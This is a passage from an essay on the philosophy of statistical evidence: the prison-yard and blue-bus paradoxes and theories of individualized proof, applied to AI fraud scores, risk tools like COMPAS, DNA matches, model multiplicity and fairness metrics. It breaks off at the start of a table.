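
Tribe conceded that if courts did punish people despite a measured doubt about their guilt, admitting it might have great value, because it could create pressure for reform. He denied that courts worked this way. But an agency that acts directly on a classifier's scores does, so his reasoning gives it a strong reason to publish its expected error rates.

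His distinction between tolerating mistakes and aiming for them still matters, because managers can start to treat an expected number of mistakes as an allowance. HMRC's wrongful suspensions stayed within its estimate, but that didn't excuse the ones a payroll check could have prevented.

### One hundred people out of ten million

Suppose a government plans to screen ten million innocent people, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrongfully detained for three months. On average, the programme will wrongly detain 100 of them. If the risks are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. The chance of detaining nobody is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so the government knows that it will detain innocent people, even though it can't say whom.

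Suppose also that the screening reduces fraud and saves each person £10. If people would regard £400,000 as fair compensation for three months' wrongful detention, the risk costs each of them £4, leaving them £6 better off. Total savings also exceed total harm, by £100 million to £40 million. Everyone therefore has reason to accept the programme, judging by their prospects beforehand. Philosophers call this an *ex ante* justification.

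Afterwards, about 100 people have lost three months of their lives so that everyone else could have £10. An *ex post* justification has to address the complaints of the people the programme actually harmed. One way is to compare each detained person's complaint with the strongest complaint anyone would have had without the programme. Without it, nobody would have lost more than £10, so the programme fails this test.

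The two approaches sometimes lead to the same conclusion. If the screening prevented 50 murders instead of saving money, each person's risk of murder would fall by 1 in 200,000. Beforehand, people would have reason to accept it if they thought death more than twice as bad as three months' detention. Afterwards, the 50 people who would have been murdered without the screening would have a stronger complaint against not having it than anyone detained would have against using it. The approaches lead to different conclusions when a great many people each gain a little, as usually happens when the aim is to save public money.

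Looking only at the people harmed would rule out too much. Picinali notes that anyone who puts a bin out for collection creates a small risk that a passer-by will trip over it. If millions of people do this, somebody will almost certainly get hurt, while the others gain only convenience. Yet few people think putting out bins is wrong.

But judging a policy only by people's prospects beforehand would permit too much. Suppose the government could save the same £10 per person by knowingly detaining 100 innocent people, chosen at random, as a warning to others. Everyone would have the same 1 in 100,000 chance of detention as before, and the total harm would be the same. Dworkin says framing someone is wrong even if the government chooses the victim by lot, because it is a new decision to do an injustice to that particular person.

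Dworkin therefore requires more than equal prospects. He argues that a government must not deliberately expose some people to a much greater risk of moral harm than others. If it openly adopts a rule that meets this condition, later applying the rule to someone who turns out to be unlucky is not a new act of unequal treatment. He compares this to holding people to the result of a coin toss they had reasonably agreed to.

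People who go through automated screening have rarely agreed to its terms and may not even know them. Dworkin's defence depends on open commitments, so it gives much less support to an agency that keeps both its threshold and its error rates secret. An agency that fears helping fraudsters could keep the exact threshold secret and still publish how many honest people it expects to flag and what will happen to them.

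One of Picinali's speakers points out that lawmakers deal with people they can't yet identify, whereas a judge faces a particular defendant, and that many of us feel it is worse to harm someone we can identify. The consequentialist replies that a wrongful conviction is equally bad whether a lawmaker or a judge is considering it. That seems right about the harm, since the 100 detained people lose just as much freedom even though the planners didn't know their names.

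But officials can do more for someone once they know who that person is. An officer holding a detained person can ask them for an alibi, which planners can't do when the person is unknown. Even if the original risk was justified, that doesn't justify keeping someone locked up when a phone call would show the mistake.

On Dworkin's account, an innocent person suffers moral harm even under a fair procedure, so the government may still owe the detained people something even if the risk was justified. In the example, paying each of them £400,000 would cost £40 million and still leave everyone else £6 better off. A government that refused to pay would be leaving 100 innocent people uncompensated so that everyone else could have an extra £4.

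## Can a high probability alone justify acting against a particular person?

Kaplan's rule uses the probability that a person is guilty, whatever kind of evidence that probability is based on. Two imaginary cases suggest that the kind of evidence matters too.

Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard. One refuses to join in, but nobody can tell which one. Prosecutors pick a prisoner at random, Jones, and charge him. He is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 90% that American judges on average associate with proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Yet most people who consider the case think a court should acquit him.

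In the other case, a bus injures someone and nobody sees which company it belongs to. The Blue Bus Company runs 90% of the buses in the area. A civil court only needs to find that the company was more likely than not responsible, but most courts would probably reject the claim. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, calls such evidence "bare" because it gives the base rate of a property in a group without distinguishing the members who have it from those who don't.

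The bus case is based on a real one, which the philosopher Martin Smith describes in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, but she sued the only company that ran a bus line on that street. The state's highest court ruled against her, though it conceded that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favor her claim.

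Courts readily accept weaker evidence of other kinds. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak compares two cases. In one, a company runs 80% of the buses. In the other, two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness identifies the right company 75% of the time. A court could rely on the witness but not on the market share, even though the witness is more likely to be wrong. Likewise, a guard who says he saw Jones attack might persuade a jury even if such guards are right only 95% of the time. Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed in experiments that people react this way, and call it the Wells effect.

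The harm of wrongful convictions can't easily explain why everyone in the yard should be acquitted. Acquitting them all spares one innocent man and frees 99 guilty ones. Kaplan's rule supports that only if a wrongful conviction is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and anyone who believed that would also have to reject the guard's word as grounds for conviction.

Part of the unease may come from knowing that the evidence against Jones is equally good against the other 99. A court that convicted all 100 would certainly convict an innocent man. If it convicted 100 people in unrelated cases, each 99% likely to be guilty, it would have about a 37% chance of making no mistakes. But the expected number of mistakes is one either way, and prosecutors in the example have charged only Jones.

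### A causal connection

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thinks people find the evidence in such cases lacking because it has no causal connection to the defendant's guilt. If a taxi looked red to a witness because it was red, the taxi's color caused the evidence. A drunken party for the red company's drivers earlier that evening would also count, because it could have caused the accident. A shared cause is enough too. If a drunk driver of a red taxi hit another car a few streets further on, the drunkenness could have caused both accidents.

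Thomson doesn't object to statistics as such. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, the figures may show that the firm intends to discriminate, which would explain why it rejected a particular applicant. Market share doesn't explain why a particular accident happened.

She thinks a causal connection matters because a jury's verdict leads directly to punishment. Jurors should therefore have something that guarantees the defendant's guilt, so that if they are right, it isn't just by luck. If a jury convicted Jones on the head count and he was guilty, it would be right only by luck, even though the odds were good.

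Critics whom Chiao cites reply that the number of attackers does depend on what Jones did. If he attacked the guard, he helped make the number 99 instead of 98. Thomson can't insist that jurors be certain of the causal connection, since witnesses are sometimes wrong, and she asks only that they be sure enough of it. But jurors can be 99% sure that Jones contributed to the count, so her requirement seems to admit the evidence she meant to exclude.

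### Would the court have convicted him anyway?

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, begin with a lottery example. Someone with a one-in-a-million ticket doesn't know that it has lost until the result comes out, even though a loss is almost certain. They can then know it by reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint means they are just as likely to be wrong as before. The difference is that if the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, whereas the odds would have been the same.

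A belief is called sensitive if the person who holds it would probably not have held it had it been false. If Jones had been the one who refused, a court relying on the head count would still have convicted him, but a court relying on the guard probably would not have, because the guard would probably not have accused him.

A rule of convicting everyone in the yard has a positive predictive value of 99%, because 99% of the people convicted are guilty. But its false-positive rate is 100%, because an innocent man in the yard has no chance of acquittal.

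Yet Enoch and his co-authors deny that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. One requires knowledge of guilt to convict, while the other meets a lower standard of knowledge but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

They distrust bare statistics for a practical reason. If courts convict prisoners based on how many took part in an attack, a prisoner who sees everyone around him joining in gains nothing by refusing. In Kaplow's terms, the penalty deters nobody because it is as likely to fall on the innocent as on the guilty. Similarly, if the largest bus company had to pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, its rivals would have less reason to drive carefully.

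Smith's counterexamples target sensitivity. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one of them has paid. Police stop Joe, who is carrying a television, and know nothing else about him. Joe stole it on impulse and would otherwise have gone home empty-handed. Had he not stolen it, the evidence against him would not exist, so the evidence is sensitive, but a court still shouldn't convict him on it. The same is true of the prison yard case if Jones went outside only to attack the guard.

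Conversely, a witness with a grudge against the bus company might tell the truth about a blue bus, even though she would have blamed the company whatever happened. Her evidence isn't sensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can properly accept it. Courts also can't use sensitivity as a test, because whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive depends on whether he is guilty. Enoch and Spectre (2019) maintain in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* that their account can deal with the counterexamples.

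The argument from incentives avoids these problems because it concerns the policy of relying on statistics rather than the details of one case. But it makes the wrong to Jones depend on what other people learn from his trial. If no future prisoner heard about his conviction, it would weaken nobody's reason to obey the law, but most people would still object to it. Enoch and his co-authors accept that when incentives don't count against statistical evidence, courts may have no good reason to reject it. They would attribute any remaining discomfort to intuitions that the law should ignore.

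### Confidence without belief

Buchak suggests that a person can be very confident of something without believing it. Suppose you leave your phone in a room with two people, Jake and Barbara, and it disappears. You know only that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. You should be about 91% confident that Jake took it, and if you had to bet, you should choose him. But you shouldn't accuse him, because you have no evidence about what he did. If a witness who is right 90% of the time said he took it, you could reasonably believe that he was the thief.

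She argues that blame requires belief. People blame others in proportion to how badly they behaved, not how likely they are to have done it. Someone who certainly stole a chocolate bar deserves a little blame, but a 20% chance that someone robbed a hungry orphan doesn't justify giving them a fifth of the blame for it. On this account, jurors can be 99% confident that Jones attacked the guard without being entitled to believe it, so they can't convict him.

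A supporter of Kaplan's rule could try to account for this by treating a wrongful conviction based on statistics as especially harmful. Buchak replies that a high enough probability would still outweigh the extra harm. She thinks it is never right to blame someone on statistics alone, even if 99.9% of people like them are guilty.

Her account fits the prison yard better than the bus case. An order to pay compensation need not express much blame, so it is less clear why a court would need a belief about which bus was involved. She also assumes that statistics can't support the belief that Jake is a thief. Her argument gives someone who would believe it at 99.9% little reason to change their mind.

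### Mistakes that need explaining

If a witness names the wrong bus company, there must be some explanation. Perhaps she lied, the light was bad, or another company had copied the logo. But if a court blames the Blue Bus Company because of its 90% market share and is wrong, there may be nothing to explain beyond the fact that the bus was among the 10% that belong to other companies.

Smith builds his theory on this difference. Evidence gives what he calls normic support to a conclusion if, given that evidence, the conclusion would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He proposes that courts require normic support as well as a high probability. The guard's testimony gives normic support to Jones's guilt, but the head count doesn't, because Jones could simply be the one who refused. Unlike sensitivity, normic support depends only on the evidence in front of the court,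 so judges can check for it without first deciding who is guilty.

Smith keeps the probability threshold because normic support alone can be weak. Many things can distort a witness's memory, so an error may be quite likely even though any particular error would have an explanation.

It is less clear why the law should prefer mistakes that have explanations. Enoch and his co-authors point out that an innocent person suffers equally from either kind, and Smith admits that he does not explain why courts should care about the difference. An explicable mistake at least gives a defendant something to investigate, such as the witness's eyesight, whereas an innocent man in the yard has nothing to challenge in a correct head count. Fair procedure is therefore a reason to value normic support, but other safeguards might give a defendant the same benefit.

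### Possibilities that nobody has ruled out

The philosophers Sarah Moss and Georgi Gardiner think that proving a claim means ruling out alternatives to it. Courts can ignore far-fetched alternatives, such as an unknown identical twin, but they must rule out those that deserve to be taken seriously. For Gardiner, a stricter standard of proof requires courts to rule out more remote alternatives. Moss adds that some alternatives deserve to be taken seriously for moral reasons, because we often owe it to people to remember that they may be exceptions to a statistical pattern.

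In the prison yard example, the obvious alternative is that Jones was the prisoner who refused. The guard's testimony rules this out, but the head count does not. A court can ignore the possibility that the guard is lying until someone gives it a reason to doubt him.

But the guard has a 5% chance of being wrong, and Jones has only a 1% chance of being the exception. If likely alternatives deserve the most attention, the court should worry more about the guard's error. Moss can say that morality decides which alternatives count, but then the conclusion rests mostly on a moral duty to Jones, and a critic who doubts that duty can reject it. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* tests Gardiner's account and two similar ones against requirements drawn from the role of standards of proof. It finds that none meets them all and recommends shifting the debate to values.

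### Is all evidence statistical?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose argument Chiao takes up, points out that eyewitness evidence also rests on generalizations. We trust a witness because people who say they saw something are usually right about it. If that generalization is good enough to convict Jones, it is hard to see why a more reliable generalization about prisoners in the yard would not be.

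Thomson answers that even when a court uses statistics on witness error to judge how sure it should be that the taxi looked red because it was red, it is still relying on a connection between the witness and that particular taxi. Thomson identifies a real difference between the two kinds of evidence but doesn't show that this difference justifies additional mistakes.

Hedden and Colyvan (2019) argue in *Legal Probabilism: A Qualified Defence* that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. Ferdinand Schoeman, an earlier skeptic, suggested that cognitive biases explain why people distrust statistical evidence. A defender of thresholds can also argue that real cases are never as simple as the prison yard example. If prosecutors offered only a head count, jurors might wonder why no guard recognized Jones and no camera filmed him, and might no longer think he was 99% likely to be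 guilty. That could explain caution in real trials, but not in an example that stipulates there is no other evidence.

Another possible defense is that statistical probabilities are fragile, because a single new witness could overturn them. Buchak tests this by adding a witness, right 75% of the time, who names the other bus company. The statistical case is no more fragile than the eyewitness case, since the market-share probability falls from 80% to 57% and the probability based on the original witness falls from 75% to 50%.

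Courts are less consistent than the philosophers' examples suggest. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* shows that courts accept purely statistical evidence in lawsuits over illnesses caused by dangerous substances. In 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz responsible for a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, given that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith thinks the logo was more than statistical evidence, because a truck with a Hertz logo that belonged to someone else would need explaining. That is plausible, but it also shows how hard it can be to tell which evidence is purely statistical.

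### A match in a DNA database

Suppose police find DNA at a crime scene and search a database of profiles. One man matches, and nothing else connects him to the crime. Lawyers call this a cold hit.

The probability that he left the DNA depends on how rare the profile is and how many people could have left it. If there are ten million possible sources and an innocent person has a 1 in a million chance of matching, about ten innocent people will match in addition to the culprit, so the man is only about 9% likely to be the source. If the chance of an innocent match is 1 in a billion, he is about 99% likely to be the source, the same as the probability that Jones is guilty. These figures assume that each possible source was equally likely beforehand, that the laboratory made no mistake and that none of the possible sources is a close relative of the culprit.

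Many people who would acquit Jones would be more willing to convict this man, and some of the theories can explain why. Enoch and his co-authors note that if he had not committed the crime, police would probably not have found his DNA at the scene. Relying on DNA also preserves the incentive to obey the law, because potential criminals rarely know whether they will leave DNA behind.

Thomson's theory can also allow a cold hit if the profile is rare enough. She imagines a witness who saw a tall, bald, left-handed, one-legged killer. If 100 men fit that description, it doesn't single out the defendant. But if the killer also had one eye in the middle of his forehead, and only the defendant fits, the description becomes evidence about him in particular.

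Smith's theory has more trouble with cold hits. An innocent man might match by coincidence, with no further explanation, so a cold hit alone would fail Smith's test. He notes that American courts have convicted people on little more than a cold hit, and that legal scholars disagree about whether they should. He leaves open whether this counts against the convictions or against his theory. The rarer the profile, the odder it seems to say that a coincidental match would need no explanation. If police already suspected the man for other reasons, the evidence as a whole could pass the test.

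Cold hits are also awkward for defenders of thresholds. If a 99% probability is enough to convict the man in the database, these defenders must either explain why it isn't enough to convict Jones or accept that it is.

### Can raising the threshold be enough?

The theories give different answers about whether any probability, however high, could justify a conviction by itself.

| View | Could a higher probability be enough? | Is a cold hit enough? |
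|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold (Hedden and Colyvan) | Yes | Yes, if the probability of guilt is high enough |
| Causal connection (Thomson) | No | Possibly, if only one person is likely to have the profile |
| Incentives (Enoch and colleagues) | Yes, if relying on it doesn't weaken incentives | Usually |
| Belief (Buchak) | Not for blaming someone | Only if it can support a belief in guilt |
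| Normic support (Smith) | No | No |
| Ruling out alternatives (Moss and Gardiner) | No, if a serious alternative remains | Only if a court can ignore the chance of coincidence |

Raising the threshold only changes how many guilty people must be in the yard with the innocent man before the court convicts him. If everyone else attacked, a court that required a probability of 99.9% instead of 99% would acquit him in a yard of 100 but convict him in a yard of 1,000. He would have done nothing differently in the larger yard, and the court would have no more evidence about him in particular.

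A cap on the false-positive rate may offer better protection, depending on which innocent people we count. Convicting everyone in the yard means convicting every innocent person there, a false-positive rate of 100%. But if the yard belongs to a prison of 1,000 people and the other 900 stayed indoors, the same rule convicts just one of 901 innocent prisoners, or about 0.1%. The cold hit has the same ambiguity, since every innocent person who shares the profile would match. An error rate therefore can't replace a judgment about whether the evidence concerns what this person did.

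Requiring a different kind of evidence means that the 99 attackers in the yard escape punishment if nobody finds any, and someone who consistently defends thresholds may consider that unacceptable. The requirement is much harder to defend for decisions that blame no one. A 99% chance that each prisoner took part is ample reason to separate them and search them all for weapons. The search may also turn up evidence about a particular prisoner, such as the guard's blood on Jones's sleeve, which the number of attackers could never provide.

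## Is an AI classifier's output evidence about the individual?

When a well-calibrated fraud model gives a claimant a score of 90%, about 90% of the people with that score have committed fraud. *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) argues that this score is the same kind of evidence as the head count in the prison yard. Both numbers describe a group and apply to a person because that person belongs to it.

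His argument covers benefits as well as punishments, and has four premises:

1. Some property determines what a person should get. A loan should go to someone who will repay it, and a child protection visit to a child who is suffering mistreatment.
2. Whoever decides must therefore have a justified belief that the person has the property.
3. Bare statistical evidence can't justify that belief, however high the probability.
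4. An algorithm's prediction is bare statistical evidence.

Holm concludes that nobody should make such decisions on an algorithm's prediction alone.

He supports the first premise with the example of a bank that lends only to people with full-time jobs. The bank checks its files and approves the applicants who have jobs, but its computer breaks before the bank pays out the loans. The bank now has to predict who has a job from education and demographic data. The same applicants still deserve loans, because only the bank's evidence has changed. For the second premise he extends Buchak's account of blame, and for the third he draws on several theories of statistical evidence, including those based on sensitivity and normic support.

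The second premise is the weakest. A bank that charges more interest as the risk of default rises doesn't have to believe that any particular borrower will default. Holm's child protection example raises another problem. An algorithm screens calls to a county about possible mistreatment and gives a girl called Hannah a score of 3 out of 10, so nobody visits her. Holm objects that the county has treated her as safe based on statistics alone. But his rule would allow a visit only if the county could justifiably believe that she was being mistreated, which it can rarely do before anyone has visited.

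Kaplan's rule handles Hannah's case better. At a 30% chance of mistreatment, a visit is worthwhile if missing a mistreated child is more than about 2.3 times as bad as visiting a family that has done nothing wrong. Holm assumes that the county sets its threshold to maximize accuracy, which means visiting only when mistreatment is more likely than not. That threshold is far too high for a visit, whatever kind of evidence the score provides.

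The main objection Holm considers is that his view sacrifices accuracy. Enoch and his co-authors thought nobody would make that sacrifice when choosing a legal system for their children. Holm answers that accuracy alone doesn't make a decision legitimate. In his view, refusing someone a loan expresses a judgment about what they merit, so the bank should settle what they are like and not merely bet on it.

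He doesn't hold to this strictly. In another of his examples, software as accurate as human experts scores images of diabetic patients' eyes, and patients with low scores wait a year for another scan. His argument would rule this out, which he finds hard to accept. He therefore allows other considerations to outweigh the demand for better evidence, provided that the agency openly justifies the trade-off. This is more plausible, but it leaves open how large a gain in accuracy or efficiency is enough.

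The eye scan is also a reason to doubt his fourth premise. The patient's disease causes the retinal damage visible in the image, so the image is evidence about that patient in a way that a loan applicant's age is not.

### A judge and a risk tool

Chiao compares two bail decisions. In one, a judge follows a tool that weighs an arrestee's age, sex and alleged crime. In the other, a judge makes up her own mind after considering the same facts, along with the arrestee's demeanor, criminal record, employment and drug use. She relies on generalizations too, such as that people without steady jobs are more likely to miss a court date. Chiao thinks the most obvious difference is that somebody has tested the tool's generalizations against data, while hers come from experience.

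This dispute is older than computers. Recht recalls a critic who said that a young offender from a group with an 80% reoffending rate did not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the offender was certain either to reoffend or not to. When doctors objected to statistics because every patient was unique, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied that the objection, if valid, would also undermine their own judgment, which comes from experience of other patients.

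Bail also differs from a trial in what the court has to decide. At Jones's trial, the court has to decide whether he attacked the guard. He either did or didn't, and statistics about other prisoners are an indirect way to find out. At a bail hearing, the court has to decide how likely the arrestee is to flee or commit a crime, and Chiao points out that a probability is a direct answer to that question.

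A human decision isn't automatically more individual than a calculated one. But a judge can ask why an arrestee missed court last time and learn that he was in hospital. A tool with no place to enter that answer can't take it into account. This is a reason to hold a hearing before relying on a score, even if the judge's own generalizations are no better than the tool's.

### Matches, detections and predictions

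Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, reach different conclusions about two kinds of software. In their first case, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because the COMPAS software rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence. The state's supreme court acknowledged that the score compared him with a similar group and did not predict his own "specific likelihood" of reoffending, but it upheld the sentence because the judge had other information.

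Schmidt and colleagues think such a score can't justify a harsher sentence by itself, because if a man with a high score never reoffends, there is nothing to explain. By contrast, if a mother testified that her son had been on a downward spiral for years and he then stayed out of trouble, there would presumably be a reason, such as a religious conversion or a new relationship. They also argue that someone who will count as high-risk whatever he does has less incentive to reform. Yet they accept that evidence like the mother's may be unreliable, so courts that preferred it might give harsh sentences to more people who would never have reoffended.

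Their other case is that of Martell Chubbs. California police arrested him in 2012 for a 1977 murder, and only DNA connected him to the crime. The first laboratory calculated that an unrelated Black person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the sample. The program TrueAllele later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016.

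Schmidt and colleagues assume that any of the roughly 800,000 Black men in California at the time could have left the DNA. Under that assumption, about 80 innocent men would match if the first laboratory's figure is right, so Chubbs would be about 1.2% likely to be the source. If TrueAllele's figure is right, he would be more than 99.9999999999% likely to be the source.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a chance match at those odds would be an extreme coincidence, so the best explanation is that Chubbs left the DNA. The match therefore has what Smith calls normic support, although Smith doubts that cold hits do. If the probability were 95%, they think the match would be bare statistics, because a second matching person would be no great surprise. They don't say at what probability a match stops being bare statistics and gains normic support. A defender of thresholds could reply that they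 have adopted a very high threshold. Schmidt and colleagues would answer that the odds matter only because they affect which explanation is best.

These cases suggest a division of classifier outputs into three kinds:

- **Matches** connect a person to a trace that someone left, such as DNA or a face on a security camera.
- **Detections** register what someone is doing at the time, such as driving too fast or carrying a gun.
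- **Predictions** use the record of people with similar traits. COMPAS scores are predictions. So are DWP's fraud scores, even though they concern requests that people have already made.

Matches and detections aren't necessarily more accurate than predictions. In its pilot, HMRC used airline data about each claimant's own travel, yet 46% of the people it flagged were eligible for Child Benefit.

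*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) explains why predictions suit some questions better than others. Suppose people with previous convictions commit 80% of local burglaries but make up 1% of the population. A previous conviction then seems to have a likelihood ratio of about 80. But that figure supports the claim that a suspect commits burglaries, and a trial is about whether the suspect committed a particular one. In one of the paper's examples, people with previous convictions commit 74% of burglaries overall but only 40% of those in wealthy areas during the day. Without knowing which figure applies, a court can't tell how strong the evidence is.

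They conclude that a profile is not evidence of guilt for a specific crime. This goes too far, because 40% is still 40 times the group's share of the population. Their example shows only that a profile can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Their argument about bail is stronger, because there the court is asking about any future offense, and a profile is directly relevant to that.

Predicting future crime isn't what makes a profile weak evidence. Di Bello and colleagues note that a motive also makes a future crime more likely, but courts accept evidence of a defendant's quarrel with the victim because it concerns the crime in question.

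### Would the evidence still work in a fairer society?

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a counterfactual test for evidence. The first step is to work out why the evidence is informative. If the reason involves an injustice, the second step is to consider whether the evidence would still be informative in a society without that injustice.

They compare two ways of directing police patrols. One program sends officers where past records show the most crime, and the other sends them where evenly spaced cameras have recorded a violent crime. Both may concentrate police in the same minority neighborhoods, where innocent residents would then suffer most of the mistakes. The cameras would work as well in a just society as they do now, but the crime records might not, because they are informative largely when segregation and lack of investment have concentrated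 crime in certain places.

DNA evidence also passes the test. Arrest records may well fail it, partly because they reflect discriminatory policing. Some predictions pass, such as the prediction that pickpockets will target a busy station, since that would happen in any society. When evidence fails, Loi and colleagues recommend more caution in using it to punish people, but they think the failure strengthens the case for using it to help them. For example, a city could still use crime records that fail the test to decide where to install better street lighting.

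Passing the test doesn't make evidence individual. A hormone level that predicted impulsive behavior would pass, but it would reveal nothing about what a particular person had done. The test also depends on guesses about a society that has never existed. Loi and colleagues accept this and think reasonable confidence is enough, but they don't say how much higher the threshold should be for evidence that fails the test.

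### When equally accurate models disagree

A person belongs to many groups, and each group can give a different probability that something is true of that person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a thousand people attend a rodeo and only 11 pay. Nine of the ten former boy scouts pay, as do two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the scouts. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses this example with slightly different numbers.

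Courts also have to choose which group to compare a person with. Chiao describes a court that used the average for Nigerian couriers to estimate how much heroin a Nigerian courier at the same airport had smuggled. It could have chosen a different group, such as couriers who also worked as toll collectors.

Machine learning automates the choice of groups, but two equally accurate models can still be wrong about different people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if accurate models disagree sharply about someone, none of their predictions about that person is reliable.

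In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how often models of similar accuracy disagree about the same person. Their data came from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to predict reoffending. They built 78 such models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models chosen at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold.

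Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, so that the prisoner gets the benefit of the doubt. This rule flagged 28% of the people who didn't reoffend and missed 31% of those who did. Single models from an earlier stage of their work flagged an average of 43% of the people who didn't reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. For the people released in 2019, that means about 200 fewer false positives and 77 more false negatives. The change is worthwhile only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

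Roth and Tolbert show that an agency with enough data can also use disagreements to improve its models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find everyone whose scores from the two models differ by more than a chosen margin. Separate the people to whom model A gives the higher score from those to whom model B does.
2. Take the larger of these groups and find out what share of it really has the property.
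3. The two models' average scores for this group differ, so at least one must be wrong. Shift that model's scores for the group to match the true share.
4. Repeat until the models rarely disagree.

Suppose model A gives 1,000 claimants an average fraud probability of 60%, model B gives them 30%, and checks show that 35% are fraudsters. The agency lowers model A's scores for these people by 25 percentage points. Each such correction reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that if the models are fairly accurate to start with, about 34,000 cases would be enough to make them agree to within 5 points on 95% of people. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use a similar method and then condense the corrected predictions into one model that people can interpret.

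As Roth and Tolbert say, the result is about averages across many people, so it can't establish Alfred's probability. In a population of a million, the remaining 5% is 50,000 people. A 5-point margin is also too wide for rare outcomes. If 1 person in 1,000 is guilty, one model could give someone a 0.1% chance of guilt and the other 5%, and the procedure would treat them as agreeing. The agency also needs to know the truth about people it would not normally investigate, which requires random checks like DWP's.

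### A threshold for each kind of output

For a match, the threshold should apply to the probability that this person left the trace. That probability depends on how many people could have left it and how often the laboratory or the software makes mistakes. If an innocent man had even a 1 in 10 million chance of matching because of such a mistake, the probability that Chubbs was the source would fall from near certainty to about 93%. Looking for errors would then improve accuracy more than a more extreme match statistic would. Defendants can't easily help find them, because companies usually keep the workings of DNA software secret.

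How strong the evidence behind a detection must be depends largely on whether anyone can check it before it does harm. Chiao thinks speed cameras could become reliable enough to issue tickets automatically, with courts presuming that the ticket is right if a driver appeals. The driver still has time to dispute the reading. Taki Allen, a teenager, had no such chance before police pointed weapons at him after a system mistook his crisp packet for a gun. Since missing a real gun could be disastrous, a low threshold makes sense for having someone look at the image, but police need much stronger evidence before they point weapons at someone.

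Kaplan's rule can set the threshold for a prediction if the flag only starts a check or if the question is itself about risk, as it is for bail. Sentencing is harder, because a longer sentence may be partly punishment for something the person hasn't done. Most of the theories of statistical evidence imply that no predicted score is enough by itself to find that someone committed fraud.

People who think a high enough probability is always sufficient will reject that limit, but few agencies have the data to verify such a probability. Among 1,000 people with a well-calibrated score of 99.9%, only about one would be innocent. To check that the true number isn't three or four, an agency would need reliable outcome data for many thousands of people with scores that high.

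An agency can also compare several equally accurate models before it acts. If one gives a claimant a 92% chance of fraud and another gives 70%, whether she is above a 90% threshold depends on which model the agency uses. The agency should treat her as below the threshold and ask her for an explanation.

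## How should the risk of being wrongly flagged be shared among people?

Even when an agency sets a sensible threshold, some innocent people may be much more likely than others to end up above it. COMPAS, the software that rated Eric Loomis likely to reoffend, is a well-known example. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, and called the software biased. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reports ProPublica's finding that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white ones as lower risk.

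Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied correctly that its ratings meant much the same for both groups. Police later arrested about 63% of the Black defendants with a higher-risk rating and 59% of the white ones. COMPAS also doesn't use race as an input. Both sides had correct figures, but ProPublica divided the false positives by everyone who wasn't later arrested, while Northpointe divided them by everyone flagged.

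### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

Long explains the conflict with a less charged example. The organizers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but they can measure only people's strides. A stride of a given length is equally good evidence of height for men and women, so they use one cut-off for everybody. In Long's figures, they wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go, and 40 of the 80 men who are. More men have long strides, so the organizers exclude more men, both rightly and wrongly. Fewer men are short enough to go, which further raises the share of them who are wrongly excluded.

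Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, which turns the earlier ceiling on the false-positive rate into an exact equation. For a base rate *b*, a positive predictive value *v* and a sensitivity *s*:

false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Let *b* be the share of people who are guilty, *s* the system's sensitivity, and *v* the share of its flags that are right. The system rightly flags a share *bs* of the population, and it makes (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong flags for each right one. The share of the population wrongly flagged is therefore *bs*(1 − *v*)/*v*, and dividing this by the innocent share, 1 − *b*, gives the false-positive rate. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 70% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and 70% of its flags are right in both.

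| Base rate | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
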